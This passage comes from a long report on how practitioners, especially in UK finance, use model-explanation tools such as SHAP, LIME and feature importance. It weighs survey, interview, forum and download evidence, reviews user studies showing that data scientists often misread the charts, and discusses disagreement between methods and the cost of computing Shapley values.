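The answers also overlap. The report describes feature importance as a general ranking of features, and a bar chart of average absolute SHAP values is such a ranking, so a firm that makes this chart could tick both feature importance and SHAP. If the shares are of AI-using firms, at least 55% of those firms must use both methods, because 72% and 64% add up to 55 points more than 81%. Firms that use permutation importance and firms that use XGBoost's gain scores would also give the same answer, although the two scores can rank the same columns very differently. The survey therefore cannot show which kind of feature importance is popular.

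Over half of the firms use three or more methods, so many must also use something besides these two, possibly LIME, partial dependence plots or counterfactuals.

The survey counts a firm as a SHAP user even if only one of its projects uses SHAP, so the share of firms using SHAP can be much higher than the share of models or people using it. The median firm using AI had nine use cases, while the median large international bank had 49. If every project had a 5% chance of using SHAP, a firm with nine projects would have a 37% chance of using it at least once, and a bank with 49 projects would have a 92% chance. Banks made up 68 of the 118 respondents, and the person who fills in the survey for a large bank may not know what dozens of teams are doing.

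Firms also choose whether to answer. *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026), by the law firm Burges Salmon, describes the 2026 survey as voluntary. For *Machine learning in UK financial services* (2022), the Bank of England and the FCA sent a questionnaire to 168 firms and got 71 responses. The response rate was 70% among firms the Bank surveyed and 21% among those the FCA surveyed. Larger firms dominated the responses, no small fintech company or start-up replied, and the report acknowledges that firms already using machine learning may be more likely to respond.

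If firms that use AI are more likely to respond, the survey could badly overstate adoption. For example, if half of 1,000 firms use AI, and 30% of the users but only 5% of the non-users respond, the survey receives 150 responses from users and 25 from non-users, giving an adoption rate of 86%. The actual survey reported the same share in 2026, after 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022. The regulators caution against comparing the waves directly.

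The explanation figures are less affected by this problem because they cover only firms that use AI. But the firms that volunteer to tell a regulator about their AI may have the most orderly controls. They also have a reason to overstate their use of explanation methods, since they won't want to tell a regulator that they can't explain their models.

### Which models those firms have to explain

SHAP's popularity in 2024 fits the models that firms were using. Gradient boosting accounted for 32% of reported use cases, far more than any other type, and random forests and decision trees were also common. Financial firms mostly had tabular data and tree-based models, like the 500-tree loan model. However, the figures on model types are not directly comparable from one survey to the next.

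| Wave | What the regulators counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Applications that firms described in detail: their most advanced one and one in a critical business area | 57% used tree-based models, 21% regression more advanced than simple linear regression, 19% neural networks |
| 2024 | All reported use cases | 32% gradient boosting, 10% transformers (the networks behind language models) |
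| 2026 | All reported AI systems | 56% generative AI |

The 2022 figure (57%) covers every kind of tree model in a few dozen showcase applications, many of which combined several techniques, while the 2024 figure (32%) covers only gradient boosting, across everything that firms reported. The drop therefore doesn't show that firms abandoned trees. Almost all of the 2022 showcases used structured data, so they provide little evidence about work with text or images.

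The rise of generative AI is too large to be explained by different definitions alone. In 2024, foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which most generative AI runs, made up 17% of use cases. Two years later, generative AI made up 56% of systems, according to DIGIT. But the share of generative systems can grow while the number of boosted models stays the same. If a firm with three boosted models among nine use cases adds twelve chatbots and coding assistants, the boosted models' share falls from 33% to 14%, but the analysts who run SHAP on them carry on as before. The 2024 shares for SHAP and feature importance do, however, now describe methods for a smaller part of what firms call AI.

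A firm that can't see inside a third-party model can use only model-agnostic tools or whatever explanation the supplier provides. Third parties supplied 39% of AI systems in the 2026 survey and 53% of those that firms rated highly material, and 34% of respondents cited limited transparency into external systems. In 2024, 46% of the firms using or planning to use AI said they only partly understood the AI they used, and the Bank of England attributed this largely to third-party models.

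The questions about explanation also differed between waves. In 2022 the regulators treated explanation as one way to validate a model. Their options included "explainability tools", defined as tools that explain a model's inner workings and go beyond input-output testing, and "black box testing", in which a developer feeds the model different inputs to understand how it makes predictions. By those definitions, permutation importance and the model-agnostic version of SHAP arguably belong under black box testing, because they only alter inputs and compare outputs, though many respondents would have filed SHAP under explainability tools. Firms reported black box testing in less than half of the cases, but comparing that figure with the 2024 ones would not show a trend.

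The 2024 survey doesn't show whether firms with more complex models used different explanation tools. More than half of respondents tested how complex their AI models were, and the AI-specific tests tended to consider factors such as the number of parameters, the data and how interpretable the model was. But the published results don't break down the use of explanation methods by these answers.

### What interviews add

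For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2020), Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about thirty people at about twenty organisations. The interviews lasted between half an hour and two hours each and let people describe what they do without choosing from a list. Feature importance was by far the most common technique, and Shapley values were its most common form. The paper appeared in January 2020, when SHAP was less than three years old, so it describes early use.

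The sample was unusual because most of the organisations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit network that develops good practice for AI, and about half were academic or non-profit. A third of the interviewees were executives, half were research scientists or engineers, and the rest were professors who talked about their consulting work, so many were not practitioners.

The company Fiddler Labs led about twenty further interviews with data scientists whose teams had no explanation tools. It sought out such teams deliberately, so their share of the interviews, about twenty in fifty, doesn't measure how many practitioners lack these tools.

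Bhatt and colleagues and the Bank of England both rank feature importance first, but they define it differently. Bhatt and colleagues use the term for local explanations, including SHAP, LIME and heatmaps drawn over images. The Bank of England uses it for a general ranking of features and counts SHAP as a separate answer. The studies agree much more on SHAP than on feature importance.

This may also explain why none of Bhatt and colleagues' interviewees had deployed a global explanation technique, whereas 72% in the 2024 survey reported what amounts to one. Bhatt and colleagues chose to concentrate on local techniques, and their examples of global ones are more exotic, such as finding the concepts a model has learned or training a simpler model to imitate it. An engineer who glanced at a tree library's importance chart in 2019 might not have thought to mention it. Practice may also have changed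 between the two studies.

The paper lists eight selected deployments. Six used feature importance, and they covered loan repayment, insurance risk, cash distribution, malicious reviews, smile detection and the sentiment of posts. One used counterfactual explanations to check applications for Medicare, the US public health insurance programme. The last measured how far an image had to change before a content filter missed it.

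At one organisation that helps lenders explain credit models, risk analysts reviewed Shapley values before a model went live to check whether the model relied on the features a human would use. Customer support staff could see each feature's contribution as a percentage. For the applicant with a 50% predicted risk and SHAP shares of 21.5, 15 and 3.5 points, they would see 54% of the gap from the average attributed to late payments. The organisation had compared Shapley values with LIME and found that LIME's explanations did not match human intuition. This comparison tested plausibility, and an explanation can seem implausible because the model itself is behaving strangely.

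The tools organisations prefer can differ widely from those they deploy. Over half of the organisations named influence functions as their tool of choice for finding which training examples had most affected a prediction, but only one had deployed them. A survey of preferences alone would therefore have overstated their use. The one organisation that deployed them, an insurer, wanted to show drivers which past customers had shaped their premiums. The calculation was too slow to use with customers, and it mostly returned anomalous drivers who influenced everyone's premium.

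Another organisation detected smiles in video of drivers. Its engineers found heatmaps helpful for judging one video at a time but could not combine them across 100 million frames, because a pixel's average importance across different scenes is meaningless. The organisation responded partly by training separate networks to detect features such as closed eyes and yawns, then putting a simple model on top to judge drowsiness. In this single case, people responded to complex data by redesigning the model instead of looking for a better explanation tool.

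More recent studies suggest that this work has become more routine. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of industry practitioners published between 2019 and August 2025. In studies from before 2022, practitioners often improvised their explanations, and many did not know the available toolkits for fairness and interpretability. For example, Hong and colleagues interviewed 22 people experienced in explainable AI who had devised their own methods because there was no established process. Since 2023, studies have more often described established requirements, internal audits and staff explicitly responsible for explanations. In a study by Habiba and colleagues, practitioners in Germany cited regulation, client demands and company risk management as reasons.

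The same review finds that practitioners increasingly adapt the output of SHAP and LIME to show the features that matter most to their audience. Both tools led the field before 2020 and were still in use in 2025, though practitioners continued to misread their results.

A review like this can suggest how practice is changing, but not what share of practitioners use each tool. Two-thirds of the studies used interviews, with 27 participants on average, and only nine of the 161 studies included anyone from Asia. The trend also comes mainly from comparing different people at different times. Companies have created more specialist jobs in responsible AI. If researchers now interview more of these specialists, explanation work will look more organised even where ordinary data scientists have not changed how they work. Vaast avoided this problem by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020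 and 2023, but asked about AI ethics in general, not explanation tools.

### Questions on programming forums

People write forum posts when something has gone wrong, so the posts are closer to a record of work in progress than surveys and interviews, which depend on what people choose to report. *Exploring the black box* (Sayyadnejad, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) analysed 999 questions about explainable AI from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites that includes the programmers' site Stack Overflow.

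SHAP dominates these discussions. The paper lists six popular tools (SHAP, ELI5, Yellowbrick, DALEX, LIME and AIF360), and SHAP has a 67.2% share, apparently of the activity around them. Troubleshooting accounts for 38% of the questions, interpreting features for 20%, visualisation and analysing models for 14% each, and concepts and applications for 7%.

Many of the problems practitioners ask about are mundane. Plot styling is the largest sub-topic, at 8.7% of a hand-checked sample, and includes questions such as how to make a SHAP chart legible on a dark background. Questions about installing the software attract the most views, averaging about 3,700 each. Questions about incompatible library versions are the least likely to be resolved, with 94% lacking an accepted answer.

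Few of the questions concern complexity. Managing large datasets accounts for 1.09% of the hand-checked sample, or about three questions, one of them from a user whose LIME explanations were slow. Questions on data complexity took the longest to resolve within their topic, 175 hours on average. The small number of questions may understate the problems, because people get no error message to post about when their explanations become unfaithful.

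The way the authors selected posts also favours SHAP. They collected questions that users had labelled with tags related to explainable AI. To find these tags, they took the 35 most popular explanation packages on GitHub, five of which had their own tags on the forums. They added two general tags, then others that often appeared alongside these seven, for a total of 17. Three of the 17 belong to SHAP or the theory behind it: "shap", "shapley" and "beeswarm", a type of SHAP plot. Permutation importance has no tag of its own, so a question about it tagged only "scikit-learn" would not be in the data.

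The number of questions also depends on how often a tool's users get stuck. A tool with 10,000 users, 1% of whom get stuck and ask for help, produces 100 questions, the same as a tool with 1,000 users, 10% of whom do. Partial dependence plots that work the first time generate no questions. Trouble alone probably can't explain a lead as large as SHAP's, but 67.2% is not an estimate of its share of users.

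### Stars and downloads

GitHub users can star a project, and researchers often use the number of stars to measure popularity. *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (2023) describes SHAP and LIME as the most used methods, based on their stars. Sayyadnejad and colleagues collected the counts below for their selection of tags.

| Package | What it does | Stars | Among the 17 forum tags |
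|---|---|---|---|
| shap | SHAP values | 19,819 | Yes |
| lime | LIME | 10,776 | Yes |
| pytorch-grad-cam | Heatmaps for image models | 7,823 | Yes, as "grad-cam" |
| InterpretML | Explainable boosting machines and other methods | 5,619 | No |
| Yellowbrick | Diagnostic charts for models | 4,116 | Yes |
| Captum | Attribution for neural networks | 4,084 | No |
| ELI5 | Permutation importance and model weights | 2,671 | Yes |
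| AIF360 | Fairness checks | 2,205 | Yes |
| DALEX | Several model-agnostic methods | 1,264 | Yes |

Starring a project takes one click, and people do it for projects they admire, mean to try, or want to find again. Few remove their stars later, so a package's total builds up over its whole life. This favours older projects, and the total rarely falls when users leave.

LIME has more than half as many GitHub stars as SHAP and four times as many as ELI5, yet Sayyadnejad and colleagues place ELI5 ahead of it in their list of tools that people discuss. Perhaps many people know LIME from its influential paper but fewer use it in their work, or perhaps LIME users ask fewer questions. The 2024 survey report gives percentages only for feature importance and SHAP, so we can't tell from it which explanation is right.

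Downloads count copies of a file, which looks more like use but includes automatic installs. If a company reinstalls all its packages to test each software change, and makes 40 changes a day, it downloads lime 200 times in a five-day week, perhaps without anyone there looking at a LIME explanation all month. Other packages can also install a tool that the user never asked for. DepScope's weekly count for lime doesn't separate these downloads from deliberate use.

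Download counts can also understate use. A bank with strict security rules may download shap once, store it on an internal server and supply 500 analysts from there. Permutation importance and partial dependence plots have no download figures of their own because they come with scikit-learn, and the same is true of the built-in importance scores in tree libraries. Nobody can tell from downloads who uses these methods and who, among millions of others, only wants to train a model. Package counts will therefore always understate them relative to SHAP and LIME, which have their own packages.

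### How far the evidence agrees

SHAP's high ranking is the best-supported finding because the sources behind it have different weaknesses. The UK survey covers regulated finance and leans towards large firms, the forums are open to anyone with a programming problem, and Bhatt and colleagues interviewed people from technology, healthcare and research as well as finance. It is hard to think of one bias that would put SHAP near the top in all of these.

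But all of the evidence is biased towards tools with distinctive names. Practitioners who run SHAP know they are using it and can tick it on a form or tag a question with it, while those who glance at a built-in importance chart may not think of it as an explanation method. Simple importance scores are therefore the most likely to be undercounted, and the 72% in the 2024 survey also suggests this.

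No source here gives the share of individual practitioners who use a given method, in finance or elsewhere. The closest figure is that 64% of firms in one industry in one country used SHAP, in a year when generative AI was a much smaller part of what those firms ran.

| Source | Year | Sample | Question asked | Result | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhatt and colleagues | 2020 | About 30 people at about 20 organisations | How does your organisation use explanations? | Feature importance most common, mainly as Shapley values | Members of one network, with many academics and executives |
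| Bank of England and FCA | 2022 | 71 of 168 firms | How do you validate machine-learning models? | Black box testing in under half of cases | Large firms, and answer options that overlap |
| Bank of England and FCA | 2024 | 118 firms | Which explanation methods does your firm use? | 81% of AI-using firms use one; feature importance 72%, SHAP 64% | Counts firms, so large ones have more chances to say yes |
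| Sayyadnejad and colleagues | 2025 | 999 forum questions | None; the authors selected posts by tag | SHAP 67.2% among six tools; troubleshooting 38% of questions | Measures trouble as well as use, and the tags favour SHAP |
| Deng and colleagues | 2026 | 161 studies of practitioners | How does industry practise responsible AI? | Explanation work more formal since 2023; teams adapt SHAP and LIME | Mostly Western participants, and different people at each date |
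| Bank of England and FCA, as DIGIT reported | 2026 | 196 firms, 105 in full | Do you use AI, and what kinds? | 86% use AI; 56% of systems are generative | Voluntary, so AI users may answer more often |

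## Why practitioners choose a tool and how well they read its output

The little evidence on why SHAP is the most popular method suggests that practitioners choose it because it is easy to install and their colleagues already know its charts, rather than because they compared the methods and found it the most faithful. Researchers know more about how well people read the charts. Most of their findings are discouraging, although users tend to say that the tools help.

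### Convenience, popularity and rigour

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (*Position*, 2026) asked 43 people about a recent project in which they had explained a model. Nine had used only interpretable models. Of the 34 who had used post-hoc methods, 24 worked in academia and six in industry, so the answers describe researchers more than practitioners.

Feature attribution was the most common choice among the 34, with 24 users (70.6%). Their 24 mentions covered 16 techniques, so no single technique, including SHAP, could have received more than nine mentions. UK financial firms seem to agree much more on which technique to use, since roughly half to two-thirds of those with AI used SHAP. The difference may be because many researchers study explanation methods for their own sake.

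| Reason for choosing a method | Users of post-hoc methods (34) | Users of interpretable models only (9) |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to implement or well documented | 18 (52.9%) | 5 |
| Popular | 16 (47.1%) | 4 |
| Backed by rigorous research and testing | 10 (29.4%) | 6 |
| Friendly interface for the end user | 8 (23.5%) | 3 |

Respondents could tick several reasons, so someone who picked SHAP both for its uniqueness proof and because it installs with one command could tick the first and third rows. Even so, 24 of the 34 did not name rigour.

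Popularity can be a sensible reason to choose a tool. A popular package usually has more worked examples, and an auditor who has seen many SHAP charts doesn't need the format explained. But if people choose a tool because others use it, its popularity attracts more users, and high usage is then weak evidence that the tool is good.

The nine users of interpretable models named rigour most often (67%), but the group is so small that if two had answered differently, the share would have been 44%. All nine had worked in machine learning for at least three years, compared with about three quarters of the 34.

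None of the four reasons concerns the data or the model, so the survey can't show whether people with more complex problems choose differently. Its one hint about resource demands is that ten of the 34 had trouble with the computing power or data their method needed, while none of the nine did.

Practitioners can find little rigorous evidence that explanation methods help their users. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model classify 617 papers on explanation from three leading machine-learning conferences. About 77% mainly proposed a new method, and 11% included a study with human users. These shares are approximate, because the language model's answers matched the researchers' own in 88% of 25 spot checks. Only 18% of the papers were mainly about feature attribution, the kind of method that most respondents used.

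### How people check an explanation

Of the 34 users of post-hoc methods, 15 compared the explanation with expert knowledge, 13 ran sanity checks suited to their subject, 12 used a quantitative metric and four ran a user study. Eight did not check the explanation. Five of them assumed it was correct because it matched their expectations, and the other three were unsure.

The most common way to check an explanation is to compare it with expert knowledge, but this mostly tests whether the explanation is plausible. A credit expert may approve an explanation that fits expectations but is unfaithful to the model. The expert may also reject a faithful explanation of a model that has learned something odd, even though the bank most needs the explanation in that case.

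Fifteen of the 34 said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality. So did three of the nine who used only interpretable models, even though their explanations could not misrepresent the model. Users of interpretable models still have to judge whether a curve makes sense and whether the intended reader will understand it.

### Faults that data scientists missed

Surveys like this one can't show whether people draw the right conclusions from a chart. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, tested this by planting faults in a dataset and watching data scientists look for them. They based the faults on interviews with six data scientists about problems in their daily work, and added them to a table from the 1994 US census. The models predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

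Eleven people at a large technology company took part. Five received SHAP charts of a gradient boosting model, and six received an interpretable model made of one curve per feature, from the InterpretML package. The two models were about equally accurate. Each participant had a tutorial, the data and a list of questions that pointed to the faults.

To imitate careless handling of missing values, Kaur and colleagues set the ages of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average in the table. The models learned that people aged exactly 38 earn more, and the charts showed a spike at that age. The researchers also introduced other faults by splitting federal employees among three categories with different names, recording education in two columns, and cutting weekly working hours into arbitrary ranges.

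In a master's thesis, *Understanding Data Scientists' use of Explainability and Interpretability tools*, Baghele (2021) repeated much of the experiment with ten participants at the Dutch bank ING. The data were credit records of people applying to borrow against their homes. The spike appeared at 78 months, the average age of an applicant's credit accounts.

| Problem | Found by, in Kaur and colleagues (11 people) | Found by, in Baghele (10 people) |
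|---|---|---|
| Missing values filled with the average, causing a spike | 4 | 9 |
| One category under three names | 1 | 1 |
| The same information in two columns | 3 | 2 |
| Arbitrary ranges for a numerical column | 3 | 1 |
| Outliers in a column | Not included | 1 |
| 20 wrong predictions are too few to show how to improve the model | 8 | 4 |
| A model trained on 1994 data may not suit the present | 10 | Not included |

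The last two rows are general questions about modelling that an experienced person could answer without any chart. The first four are faults in the data. Kaur and colleagues' participants found these faults 11 times out of 44, and Baghele's participants found them 13 times out of 40. Without the spike, the counts fall to 7 out of 33 and 4 out of 30. Marking was also generous in both studies, because participants only had to express confusion or suspicion to get credit.

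The technology company's participants were still confident, rating their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7 on average. One noticed that age 38 had the strongest effect on income and decided that this made sense, but could not say why. Another ran a statistical test on the table and took its agreement with SHAP about age as confirmation, but the two agreed because the test used the same corrupted column as the model. The SHAP chart may well have been faithful to the model, but the participants were wrong to trust the data behind it.

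The tools' reputation made this worse. One participant who did not fully understand SHAP values reasoned that because the tool was popular, it must show them for a reason. Another thought that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right". When people both choose a tool and trust its output because it is popular, they are less likely to notice errors.

By contrast, none of Baghele's ten participants cited the tools' popularity, and nine noticed the spike. Their more common failing was to notice something odd but not investigate it. One wondered whether two columns held the same information, then explained each as a separate feature. Baghele found this kind of under-use in five participants and over-trust in three.

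The two groups also differed on whether to deploy the model. ING's participants rated their willingness at 2.85 out of 7. Some cited the model's low accuracy, so their caution was not only about the explanations. They also worked in banking, with a kind of data that banks know well, and four wanted to ask colleagues on the business side whether the results made sense. Over-trust at one technology company is therefore a poor guide to how analysts at a bank behave. The studies agree that people rarely notice a fault that doesn't produce an obvious pattern on a chart.

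### Charts with the wrong labels

Eleven people are too few for meaningful percentages, so Kaur and colleagues followed the sessions with an online survey of 197 data scientists. As in the sessions, each participant saw either SHAP or the interpretable model. About half saw normal charts, and the rest saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared to be the most important.

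The people shown the rearranged charts were less confident that the model was reasonable, so they took in some of the content. But they rated it about as ready for deployment as the others did, and were no more likely to voice suspicions. Across all the groups, about two-thirds rated the model as ready. Many cited intuition or the model's performance figures as their reasons. The deployment was hypothetical and nothing was at stake, so the survey may exaggerate how readily these people would release a real model.

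Their descriptions of the charts are harder to excuse. Kaur and colleagues asked what the score axis represented. Among respondents, 5.6% explained it accurately for charts of single predictions, and 1.9% did for charts of the whole model. Around half showed no understanding, and many of these thought the scores were the model's predictions or the labels in the data. Others repeated the axis title. A person can rank features correctly without knowing how to define a SHAP value, but someone who mistakes a feature's share of 0.15 for a 15% risk of default will misreport the applicant's score.

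Participants who saw the interpretable model read their charts more accurately and with less effort than those who saw SHAP. The two packages had different charts and different underlying models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of interpretability. It is still relevant to the choice of tool, since practitioners get a package's charts along with its method.

People who had used machine learning for longer read the charts somewhat more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. They were also less likely to find the explanations reasonable. That correlation was weak (−0.17), although the paper calls it strong.

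A smaller test at LMU Munich had a similar result. In *Explainability for Embedding AI*, Weber (2025) asked 21 people, 14 of them computer science students, to use SHAP and LIME to judge whether a model of California house prices worked as intended. Weber had corrupted the incomes for a quarter of the expensive areas and swapped the labels of the longitude and number-of-households columns. The charts then showed latitude as very important and longitude as nearly irrelevant, which is odd because a location depends on both. Participants liked both tools and felt that they understood the model. Two of them found a fault using SHAP, and one found a fault using LIME.

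Because so many participants were students, Weber's result is a better guide to how beginners fare than to practice in companies. The same project's earlier survey of 17 people suggests that experience matters. Half of the more experienced participants saw at least some benefit in the tools for finding faults, while the less experienced were all uncertain or sceptical. Weber suspects that experts may use explanations mainly to confirm problems they already have in mind.

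### When two explanations disagree

Using a second explanation method is a safeguard, but it may contradict the first. Over half of the UK firms surveyed in 2024 used three or more methods. Krishna and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 84% said they encountered such contradictions in their everyday work. The team used these interviews to develop measures of disagreement, which they applied to several datasets, kinds of data and models.

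Measures of disagreement can compare the top features in two explanations, their order, and their signs. Suppose the bank uses both SHAP and LIME to explain the score of a third applicant, who has a debt ratio of 60%, and gets these results in percentage points.

| Feature | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Debt ratio | +12 | +2 |
| Late payments | +5 | +9 |
| Income | −3 | +4 |

The two lists share one of their top two features, late payments. They agree on the sign of two features out of three. For the order, an analyst can use Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones:

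ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / [n(n² − 1)]

Here n is the number of features, and d is the difference between a feature's two ranks. Debt ratio ranks first in one list and third in the other, and the other two features each move by one place. The squared differences add up to 6, so ρ = 1 − 36/24 = −0.5.

SHAP and LIME may both be right about debt ratio. If predicted risk jumps at a debt ratio of 40% and is flat above that, SHAP, which compares the applicant with a typical borrower, will show that a ratio of 60% adds a lot of risk. LIME with a narrow width uses only similar applicants with ratios near 60%, and among them the exact ratio hardly affects the prediction. The bank can settle this conflict by deciding which comparison it wants. The conflict over income might have a similar cause, or it might come from random sampling or from altered inputs that no real applicant resembles, and the bank can't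 tell which from the numbers alone.

Krishna and colleagues call for evaluation metrics that would help practitioners tell reliable explanations from unreliable ones. Without such metrics, people use rules of thumb. Some keep the explanation that fits their intuition. A credit organisation in Bhatt and colleagues' interviews, for example, preferred Shapley values to LIME for this reason. Others trust the better-known tool or ask an expert. These rules let people choose an explanation, but they favour the one that is easier to believe, whether or not it is more faithful. In Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey, eight of the 34 users said they had not known which method to choose.

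Another response is to change the model. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training it partly for agreement between explanation methods, so that a team can decide how much disagreement to accept. Two methods can still agree and both be wrong, for instance if both pair an applicant's four late payments with the income of someone who always pays on time. Agreement should raise confidence only if the methods are unlikely to make the same mistake.

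### A fact about the model or a fact about the world

Even a perfectly faithful explanation describes only the model. If SHAP gives late payments a large positive share, the bank knows that its model predicts a higher risk for people who pay late. It does not know that late payments make default more likely when everything else is equal, because the model may use them as a stand-in for something else. It has even less reason to conclude that reminding people to pay on time would prevent defaults.

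In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024) looked for this error in 181 business research papers that used SHAP or LIME. They judged that 42.5% treated explanations of a model as evidence about the data behind it. One paper, for example, took SHAP values as a sign of which smartphone features customers prefer. The share was 16.1% among the 56 papers in leading journals and more than half among the other 125. The academics who wrote these papers had reviewers or at least expected them, but people who write a company's internal slides often don't.

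Practitioners are also tempted to read an explanation of a model as an explanation of the world. An economist at ING, interviewed by Baghele, described the purpose of SHAP in causal terms, as seeing "what is driving what". In Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey, 20 of the 34 users of post-hoc methods wanted to understand patterns in their data, and as many wanted to build trust. Eight of the nine respondents who used only interpretable models also wanted to understand patterns. These respondents can make the same mistake, because an interpretable model can also rely on a variable that only stands in for the cause.

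Wang and colleagues then measured how closely explanations of a model match the process that generated the data. This requires knowing that process, so they simulated 81 datasets of 5,000 rows, varying the number of features, the correlations between them, and the number of curved effects and interactions. For each dataset, they trained several kinds of model, kept the best one and explained it with SHAP and LIME.

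They scored the explanations on direction and strength. To score direction, they changed one feature slightly and checked whether the explanation and the true outcome moved the same way. For example, if a higher debt ratio raises the true risk, its SHAP share should also rise. A score of 0.5 is about chance. To score strength, they calculated Spearman's correlation between the explanation's ranking of features by importance and the true ranking.

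Average scores were high, and higher for SHAP than for LIME, but scores on some datasets were far lower. In the worst cases, SHAP's score for strength and LIME's score for direction fell to about 0.5. Simulated datasets can't be used to estimate how often this happens with real data. An analyst working with real data can't tell a bad case from a good one, because nobody knows the true process that generated the data.

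An accurate model was necessary for a good match but did not guarantee one. Each five-percentage-point increase in accuracy was associated with a rise of about 0.10 in SHAP's direction score. But Wang and colleagues also compared the ten best models for each dataset, and the feature rankings sometimes differed greatly even though the models' accuracies were within three percentage points of one another. In one dataset with 20 features, SHAP ranked the same feature first for one model and eleventh for another. An analyst who trained only the first model would have reported that feature as the main finding.

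The more the SHAP rankings agreed across equally accurate models, the closer they came to the true ranking, with a correlation of 0.79 (0.70 for LIME). The correlations for direction were much weaker, at 0.33 for SHAP and 0.22 for LIME. Agreement between the models' predictions was almost useless as a guide to the ranking. An analyst can therefore train ten good models instead of one and compare their importance charts. If the charts differ, none of them is a safe basis for a claim about borrowers. Averaging the ten explanations improved SHAP's direction scores a little, but serious failures remained.

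Wang and colleagues recommend using explanations to suggest hypotheses and other methods to test them. They cite a study that used SHAP to find features that might affect whether restaurants survive, then estimated the effects of those features with a causal inference method. The bank could test its reminders by sending them to a random half of its borrowers and comparing defaults between the two halves.

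### Explanations for other people

Many explanations are meant for someone other than the analyst. Half of Moshkovitz and colleagues' 34 users included experts from other fields in their intended audience, and ten included people with no relevant expertise. Fifteen had trouble understanding the results or explaining them to end users, and the same number did not know how to check the results.

Umm-e-Habiba, Habib and colleagues (2024), in *How do ML practitioners perceive explainability?*, interviewed 14 practitioners at 11 companies, nine of them German. These practitioners often used SHAP and LIME to understand a model themselves, but typically made different explanations for other people, adapted to their needs. A survey that covers only tools will therefore miss the explanations that customers receive.

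Decker, Gross and colleagues (2023), in *The Thousand Faces of Explainable AI Along the Machine Learning Life Cycle*, found the same need in 36 interviews at Siemens, start-ups, research institutes and technical associations. Interviewees thought explanations could do more than summary statistics to help data scientists work with subject experts, provided the explanations used the experts' own terms. Decker and colleagues give the example of a model trained on raw sensor readings over time. An engineer used to thinking about vibrations may understand its behaviour better in terms of frequencies.

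Data scientists want more context too. In *How to explain it to data scientists?*, Degen, Min and Nagaraja (2025) asked 12 Siemens data scientists what they would need from a future system that builds and maintains models semi-automatically. Their requests included three things that a bar chart of feature importance doesn't show: how balanced the dataset was, how the system had prepared the raw data, and which benchmarks a new model had to beat.

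Tailoring an explanation can also introduce errors. A loan officer may prefer to hear that late payments are the main reason the applicant at 50% scores above average, which is correct and shorter than a list of SHAP values. But if the bank then tells the applicant that paying on time will bring approval, it is making a promise that SHAP can't support, because SHAP values only explain the model's score.

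### Do the tools help?

Most people who use explanations say the explanations help. In Moshkovitz and colleagues' study, 15 of the 34 users of post-hoc methods said the method had helped significantly with their goals, 11 said moderately, five slightly, and one not at all. The other two said the question did not apply. Of the nine users of interpretable models, seven said significantly and two moderately.

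Moshkovitz and colleagues caution that people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to answer, and they note that Kaur and colleagues had already seen enthusiasm in people who misread the charts. Weber's participants were also satisfied with their tools, even though the tools had shown almost none of them the faults. However, *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (Dhaini, Müller and colleagues, 2025) reports low satisfaction among people interviewed about language systems.

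However, the experiments also have weaknesses. Baghele's sessions lasted about an hour and used an unfamiliar model, while the same work in a real project takes days or weeks, and practitioners can go back to the raw table and ask a colleague why so many customers have the same value in one column. Some of the data scientists Decker and colleagues interviewed used explanations extensively to trace specific errors to their causes, although others doubted that the methods could handle complex models and relied on performance figures. Ribeiro and colleagues' newsgroup classifier, which depended on the word "Posting", shows that an explanation can reveal a fault that doesn't show up in accuracy scores.

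How much an explanation helps people depends on what they use it for. A chart with a spike at age 38 is useful to anyone who goes back to the table to find out why the spike is there, even if they can't define the axis. Reports of that kind of help are believable, but they are much weaker evidence that the explanations were faithful, because 15 of the 34 people surveyed said they did not know how to check.

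None of the three fault-finding studies included a group without explanation tools. Four of Kaur and colleagues' 11 participants noticed the spike, but fewer or more might have noticed it from the table and the accuracy score alone. To measure how much the charts help, researchers would have to give the same faulty data to two similar groups of practitioners and let only one group use the charts.

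## What larger and more correlated tabular data does to explanations

SHAP needed only eight average predictions to explain the applicant at 50%, because the model had three features. If the bank buys its 300 extra columns, no computer can finish the same calculation, and the software has to estimate the shares from a random sample. Many of the new columns will also be near-copies of old ones, so two exact calculations can give different answers, each correct for a different question. Extra rows, by contrast, mostly make explanations more reliable.

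### What exact Shapley values cost

An exact Shapley value uses the model's average prediction for every subset of known features. M features have 2^M subsets, so each added feature doubles the number of averages to compute. Each average requires one prediction per background row, with that row supplying the values of the unknown features. The table assumes 100 background rows and a model that makes a million predictions a second.

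| Features | Subsets | Predictions for one applicant | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 800 | Under a millisecond |
| 10 | 1,024 | About 100,000 | 0.1 seconds |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | About 105 million | Under 2 minutes |
| 30 | About 1.1 billion | About 107 billion | 30 hours |
| 40 | About 1.1 trillion | About 110 trillion | 3.5 years |

With 303 columns, the number of subsets has 92 digits.

Other methods scale far better. Permutation importance with five shuffles per column needs about 30 million predictions to cover the whole table of 303 columns and 20,000 borrowers, which takes half a minute at the same speed. LIME need not make more predictions as columns are added, since the user sets the number of altered copies, but it then has to estimate more coefficients from the same number of copies. For the bank's boosted trees, a version of SHAP called TreeSHAP avoids the doubling by using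 the structure of the trees, so sampling matters most for models that have no such shortcut.

### How KernelSHAP samples subsets

KernelSHAP's weighted regression looks for one share per feature such that, for each sampled subset S, the shares of the known features add up as closely as possible to the change in the average prediction. In the notation used earlier, and following the form in *Prediction via Shapley Value Regression* (2025), it minimises the average of

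[v(S) − v(none) − (sum of φⱼ for the features j in S)]²

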